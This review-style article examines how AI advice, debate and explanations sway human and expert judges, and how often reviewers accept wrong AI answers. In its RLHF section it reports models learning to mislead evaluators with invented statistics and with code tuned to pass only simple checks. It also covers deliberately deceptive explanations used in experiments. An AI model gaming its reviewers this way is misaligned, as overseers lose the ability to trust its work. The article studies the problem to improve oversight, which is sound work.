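Khan and colleagues found a similar result in other tests, which used language models as judges. Making the consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate, because it helped wrong answers more than right ones. This may be because chatbots already argue well for the truth and poorly for falsehoods, so their arguments for falsehoods have more room to improve.

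In a second test, also with model judges, judges were most accurate when they saw only verified quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Quotations give a judge limited access to the source, while the arguments around them help a deceiver explain the quotations away. The people who could read the passage while judging showed a weaker version of this pattern, in which quotations helped slightly and arguments didn't help.

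Khan and colleagues point out that if nobody can verify quotations, a dishonest adviser could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Users face the same problem with many chatbot answers about documents they haven't read.

Consultancy can also make people more confident in mistaken beliefs about real events. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after 448 consultancies and 448 debates, and were more accurate after the debates. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate. People who question an adviser and hear no objection may feel that they have tested the answer.

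### Models in place of human judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions that involve images. Every judge was a language model standing in for a person. When the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong, judges were less accurate than they were with two advisers debating opposite sides, on every kind of task. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with no advice when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when advisers and judge had the same information.

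Results from model judges are weak evidence about people. Khan and colleagues tested consultancy with both, and the models were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 78% for people. If a consultant can push a judge's accuracy almost to chance, deception will look dangerous in every subject. The ordering of consultancy and debate may carry over to people, but we can't infer the missing human error rates for logic or mathematics from these results.

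### Training that rewarded approval

In the consultancies, researchers ordered the adviser to defend a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave their model no such order. They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of. The experiment counts as training to convince because the developers rewarded approval and did nothing to make the model lie.

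For reading comprehension, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They ran the training twice, each time using a different model to provide the reward. One predicted whether people would accept an argument, based on judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected. The other predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to solve problems from the APPS collection and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

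People then judged 250 answers from before each training run and 250 from after it. For reading comprehension, 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

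| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training | Increase | Share of previously rejected wrong answers that now passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for predicted acceptance | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points | 41% |
| Reading, reward for general preference | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points | 44% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points | 26% |

The last column shows the net loss of resistance, which is each increase divided by the share of wrong answers that people rejected before training. The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often because the wrong ones had become harder to recognise.

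After the training, readers with the story in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, more than the half expected by chance. They outright rejected less than the remaining third, because "I'm not sure" also counted as a rejection. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers had dismissed applicants who blindly agreed with the model, and the remaining readers used the full three minutes both before and after training.

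Training changed the model's arguments so that a quick check would not expose their flaws. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics about free access to research, and a reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right.

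Wen and colleagues also describe arguments that quote selectively from the passage. Yet their summary of the training data lists only the question and answer options as the model's input, not the passage. If that list is complete, the model must have recalled or invented its supporting details. Readers could in principle have caught any invented quotation by searching the passage, which makes the high acceptance rates more striking. Catching a real quotation taken out of context would require much more reading.

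### Why programs were only somewhat safer

If the theory is right, people should be harder to mislead about code than about a long story, because they can run a program. Programmers did accept fewer wrong answers at the start than readers did, and their resistance fell less. But they also had more than three times as much time, had different training and judged a different model, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

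Running a program helps only if the judge chooses an input that exposes the error. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but it starts from zero and replaces that value whenever it reaches a larger number. It correctly returns 5 for the list 2, 5, 1, but for −3, −1 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. A judge who tries only positive numbers will wrongly conclude that the program works, like a judge who tests the false proof only on pairs of different numbers.

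In a pilot, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Based on this, training rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which favoured programs that would pass the checks people actually make. One trained program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but failed about three quarters of the tests that came with the problem. Programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to depend on their tests.

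The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests, but still made more errors. They remained more cautious than the readers. After the model was trained, readers more often said they were completely sure of a wrong answer, while the students mostly chose 75% confidence.

The reward itself seems to have caused the damage. In a smaller comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for answers that were actually correct, and wrong answers then misled people far less often. On the reading task, these models' arguments were mostly unconvincing and left people unsure.

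### Three aids for checking an AI's answers

The experiment closest to a direct test of source access used short articles instead of long stories. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to write plausible false answers, then edited them to match the style of the true ones.

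One of the articles was about feeding predators to stop them from raiding the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The true finding was that the share of nests raided fell from 53% to 22%. The false answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings dropped by 70%. It sounds plausible, but anyone who finds the right paragraph can see that the numbers don't match.

People received one of three aids at random: the whole article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an explanation by the same AI model. The researchers told the model to justify the answer whether it was true or false, so its explanations of false answers were deliberately deceptive. Sometimes the model explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations.

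| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates follow from the two rows above them. Accepting a right answer adds to both rows, accepting a wrong answer adds only to the first, and rejecting a wrong answer adds only to the second. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, the first row exceeds the second by 0.3w − 0.3(1 − w), or 0.6w − 0.3. For the explanation the difference is 0.057, so w is about 0.60. Irons and colleagues directly tested how well people spotted wrong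 answers and found that they did significantly worse with explanations than with either of the other aids.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, which could give a false sense of safety. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with either the article or the paragraphs.

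People were similarly accurate with all three aids when the answer was a simple fact, such as where a study took place. When the answer combined several points, such as the main threats to an animal, they did better with the whole article than with the explanation. Irons and colleagues added this comparison after planning the study, but the result makes sense, since a list of threats requires several checks and nothing in the list shows that an item is missing.

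Two features of the design probably widened the gap. The researchers said that "a different AI will check the answer", so participants may have read the explanation as an independent second opinion. The researchers also removed data from people who never opened the article, so the 26% excludes them.

### Source access and error rates side by side

| Experiment | What judges could consult | Time | Wrong answers accepted |
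|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues, explanation | Nothing else | 25 seconds on average | About 60% |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | Quotations the consultant chose | No clock | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations the consultant chose | No clock | 13% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations the consultant chose | Three rounds | 22–44% |
| Irons and colleagues, paragraphs | Three paragraphs | 33 seconds on average | About 19% |
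| Irons and colleagues, article | A short article | 46 seconds on average | About 26% |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, before training | A long passage | Up to 3 minutes | 41–47% |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, after training | A long passage | Up to 3 minutes | 65–70% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs, before and after training | A program they could run | Up to 10 minutes | 30% and 48% |

The experiments by Parrish and colleagues don't fit in the last column because their judges saw arguments for both answers. When shown the arguments, the judges chose the wrong answer 28–32% of the time when they had 90 seconds, and 13–21% of the time when they had five minutes and could also abstain.

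The error rate in the table is highest for people who had the whole passage and lowest for people who had only quotations, which gives no support to the idea that access to the source reduces errors. But the studies also differ in who was arguing, how the researchers picked the questions, how long the text was and how much of it people had time to read. Comparisons within a study are safer. With access unchanged, training for approval raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 18 to 24 points. Replacing an article or a few paragraphs with an explanation raised it by 34 to 41 points on the same questions. Because either change can move the result that far, a comparison across studies can't isolate the effect of access.

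Even the 34-point effect found by Irons and colleagues mixes two changes, because the people who lost the article also gained a deceptive argument. Two earlier experiments kept the argument and changed only the access to sources. Si and colleagues added Wikipedia passages, and Kim and colleagues added links. These additions made people only six to eight points less likely to go along with a wrong explanation, so a large part of the 34-point harm may have come from the explanation itself. However, some of the passages were incomplete and most people never opened a link, so a complete article that people read could protect them better.

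## What experts catch, and what follows for judging expert-level work

Most participants in the experiments so far were not specialists in the subjects they judged. Lay readers couldn't test the last step of the false melanoma argument because that required medical training, which a dermatologist has. If experts can generally catch such errors, deceptive explanations mislead mainly lay people. Studies of clinicians, radiologists and tutors only partly support this, and they raise doubts about how much an expert's approval can prove about the quality of an AI's work.

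### A visible flaw that clinicians missed

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read each patient's symptoms and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). They judged two cases alone, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and three with predictions from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or older.

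About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray on which the model had based its prediction. Without any AI, accuracy was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives the accuracy with each kind of advice:

| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The drop was 2.3 points smaller with heat maps, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may not have helped.

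These heat maps showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in elderly patients, so they were not deceptive explanations. Anyone who understood them had a good reason to ignore the prediction. The trial therefore tested whether experts use a visible warning, which should be easier than resisting a skilful argument. Knowing a lot about lungs doesn't teach clinicians to read a heat map of a model's attention, but Jabbour told the university that they have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

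### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) described the plan for a trial that was closer to ordinary chatbot use, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the results. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations by ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional reference materials. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

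| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these figures. If the scores are averages over all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three sound ones, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The scores also include physicians who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

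The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. It also had no group that saw wrong diagnoses without reasons. Even so, the physicians had professional knowledge, reference materials, more than 12 minutes per case and a course on the tool's weaknesses, all of which quiz takers lacked.

A warning about particular answers seems to help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave flawed recommendations in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on accuracy ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points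 higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

In the simple model of checking, a red light raises c where it is most needed. But physicians may also have rejected an answer just because its light was red, which would mean trusting three other AIs instead of the first. The result would then depend on how well those three models recognise errors, and the light would be green on any problem they all get wrong.

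### How much experience helps

The clearest evidence that experience protects people comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category on a standard breast-imaging scale, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

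| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The least and most experienced groups differed by less than 3 points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would see almost no benefit from experience. Even the very experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated and made errors in 30% of the later cases, so we can't tell from this study how often radiologists go wrong with a real product.

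*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. It describes a study in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Medical training may not help when the error lies outside medical knowledge. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) covers two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI labelled patients with an invented disease as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment,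 and doctors still made the same mistake. Lay people had given very similar answers in an earlier study.

The doctors had all the data they needed, but the disease was invented, so their medical experience couldn't help them see that the AI's classification was wrong. They had to compare recovery rates, which takes statistical skill. This suggests that being a professional helps people catch such errors only if their profession has taught them the check that the problem requires.

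### Tutors who overruled the AI

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Both groups judged whether tutors' messages praising students for solving a mathematics problem were effective. The study counted praise as effective if it was specific and credited effort, so a bare "good job" failed. GPT-4's verdicts were right in 80% of cases. It was not told to make mistakes, so its explanations for the wrong verdicts were misleading but not deliberately deceptive.

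| Share of participants' answers that were wrong | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| **On messages that GPT-4 misjudged** | | |
| Without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| With GPT-4's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| With the verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| **On messages that GPT-4 judged correctly** | | |
| Without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| With GPT-4's verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| With the verdict and written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

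Tutors resisted GPT-4's wrong verdicts better than non-tutors did, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Since most verdicts were correct, non-tutors had higher overall accuracy, 74.7% compared with 71.2%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise. But the result depends heavily on how often the AI is right. By the table's figures for verdicts without reasons, tutors would be more accurate if GPT-4 were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

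The tutors were also probably not experts at this task. Without AI they were no more accurate than the others, and their average age was 22. Their behaviour looks more like general scepticism than skill at spotting errors. Medical Economics reports that the tendency to override algorithms is strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. That habit would look like expertise in any study where the AI was usually wrong.

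Written reasons raised the tutors' error rate on GPT-4's mistakes by 9 points and the non-tutors' by about 4, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. When the interface also highlighted parts of the message, the groups' error rates still differed clearly (71.8% for tutors and 83.9% for non-tutors), so we can't yet conclude that written reasons generally cancel out the advantage of experience.

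### What an expert's approval is worth

An expert's approval is evidence that an answer is right only if the expert approves right answers more often than wrong ones. The ratio of the two rates measures how strong the evidence is. If an expert approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3, and an approval triples the odds that the answer is right. If the expert approves 90% of both, an approval leaves the odds unchanged.

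The tutoring data let us calculate this ratio because each message had only two possible verdicts, so if a tutor and GPT-4 were both wrong about a message, they must have agreed.

| When tutors gave their answer | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing GPT-4's verdict | 74.9% | 51.6% | 1.45 |
| After seeing the verdict | 79.4% | 66.0% | 1.20 |
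| After seeing the verdict and reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 1.13 |

GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. When a tutor who hadn't seen its verdict reached the same answer, the chance that GPT-4 was right rose to 85%. Reading GPT-4's explanation made tutors more likely to agree with it, but their agreement was then weaker evidence that it was right, raising the chance only to 82%.

For the radiologists, the published averages give only a minimum for the ratio, because someone who rejects a wrong category may choose another wrong one. The ratio was at least 1.5 for very experienced radiologists and at least 1.0 for inexperienced ones. If it was exactly 1.0, a hospital could not have used an inexperienced radiologist's agreement to judge whether the suggestion was right.

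A second approval adds much only if the two reviewers would make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 2.25. If both read the same persuasive explanation and are misled at the same step, the second approval adds little.

Training an AI on reviewers' approval can also lower the ratio. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this training raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 41% to 65%. Even if readers had accepted every right answer before and after training, the ratio would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.5. Those readers were not specialists, but nothing in the method limits it to lay people. Developers who use experts' approval as a reward may therefore make the judgments they rely on less reliable.

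### Whether experts can check expert-level work

If wrong explanations are most persuasive where checking is hard, and expert-level work is hard to check even for experts, then an expert's approval is weak evidence that such work is correct.

The claim that wrong explanations mislead most where checking is hard combines two possible effects. People may accept wrong answers more often in such cases, or explanations may do more to make those answers convincing. The evidence for the first effect is better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and lay people in the experiment by Fan and colleagues trusted wrong answers more on harder questions. But explanations added almost nothing to the effect of a wrong verdict on trivia, which participants also had no means of checking. The argument doesn't depend on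 explanations being the cause, though, because an expert's approval is equally worthless whether the AI's reasons or its reputation produced it.

The experiments that compared several subjects used lay participants, so they show which subjects are hard for non-specialists to check. The order of difficulty may be different for specialists. Comparing lay people with more and less education is a poor substitute for testing specialists in their own fields.

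Work is usually called "expert-level" because it takes an expert to produce, but how hard it is to check varies. A three-colouring of a large network, for example, can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Other work takes almost as much skill to check as to produce. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

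Defenders of expert review reply that specialists can check work in ways others can't. The First Proof attempts support them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI was confident in one of its proofs but came to regard it as incorrect after experts gave feedback. The radiologists' experience also supports them. These cases show that expertise can raise e, the chance that a check exposes the error. It doesn't necessarily raise c, the chance that the expert checks at all, even when the expert has the knowledge and reference materials to do so, as the physicians in Pakistan did.

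Experts may also be at a disadvantage if they treat professional style as a sign of quality. The most misleading explanations that Fan and colleagues tested resembled expert communication. They had a neutral tone, cited authoritative evidence and used a kind of reasoning that suited the subject. Specialists may see through the imitation more easily than the study's participants did, but only if they examine the content.

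The argument therefore holds for work that experts don't check or can't check in the time they have. It fails for work where they have a decisive test and use it. One subject can include both kinds of work.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

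About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such a proof could contain errors. This warning is about honest mistakes, and nobody has suggested that the company told the model to deceive.

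The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found it.

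Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because it reflects only what people found in one day, when almost no one had read most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

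Checking a mathematical result that has a Lean proof is very different work from checking one that doesn't, even when both belong to the same branch of mathematics and are equally difficult. With a Lean proof, a computer checks the logic, and the reader has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of such results.

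Lean can accept a proof even when the formal statement doesn't match the manuscript's claim. Suppose a manuscript claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers that are also odd. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is true and Lean would accept a proof of it. A real slip of this kind would probably be hidden in a technical definition, but a specialist would have to check only the definitions and the statement, not hundreds of steps.

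When there is no Lean proof, a specialist has to follow the whole argument, which is very hard in some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out. His verdict is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct, since a correct proof can be badly written. Approval from a reader who could follow only part of it would also be weak evidence.

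Specialists are also scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. If each of the 372 families has one main result and 42% of these have Lean proofs, about 216 do not. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, which is a guess, the work would take one person more than eight years, or 216 specialists two weeks each. Either way, it would take far more time than the three hours of computing.

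OpenAI had made an earlier, smaller release easier to check. In August it published ten results, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks that in October, too, OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

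### Measuring reviewers before trusting them

To measure how often reviewers approve wrong answers, an organisation can plant answers it knows to be wrong among the work they review. Without these, a reviewer who accepts everything seems accurate if the AI is usually right. Judging an individual reviewer takes far more planted errors than the four wrong verdicts each tutor saw with each version of the interface. Even if a reviewer catches all of 30 planted errors, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 10% (by a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number planted).

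The planted errors should resemble the ones an AI makes. An error a researcher inserts by hand may be easier to find than one a strong model makes in a genuine attempt at a problem. OpenAI could supply realistic material from the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Sutherland has called on the company to publish these problems for the sake of open science. If it also published the failed attempts, those that look like complete proofs would make a good test for reviewers.

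Results need to be broken down by subject, difficulty and the kind of check available. In an invented example, 42% of mathematical results have Lean proofs, and 1% of those are wrong, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall error rate for mathematics is then about 9%, which would badly mislead a reader of either kind of result. Difficulty should be measured by how well comparable experts do without AI, as in the two unaided cases that Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician.

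Reviewers also need the source material and enough time to use it. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that this isn't sufficient, because the physicians had both and the planted errors still lowered their scores. It may also help to have experts record their own answer before they see the AI's, which the tutoring figures suggest would make their agreement more informative. Experts could also state what they checked, because a simple approval doesn't show whether they verified every step or just found no mistake. This record is more important for a long proof, where nobody can produce an independent answer in an afternoon.

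Error rates from quizzes are a poor guide to how often experts will misjudge expert-level work. Experts know more than quiz takers, which should lower the rate, but they judge longer work with subtler errors, which could raise it. Even within one profession, a single figure can be far off. When radiologists read the same mammograms with the same wrong suggestions, 80% of readings were wrong in the least experienced group and 55% in the most experienced.
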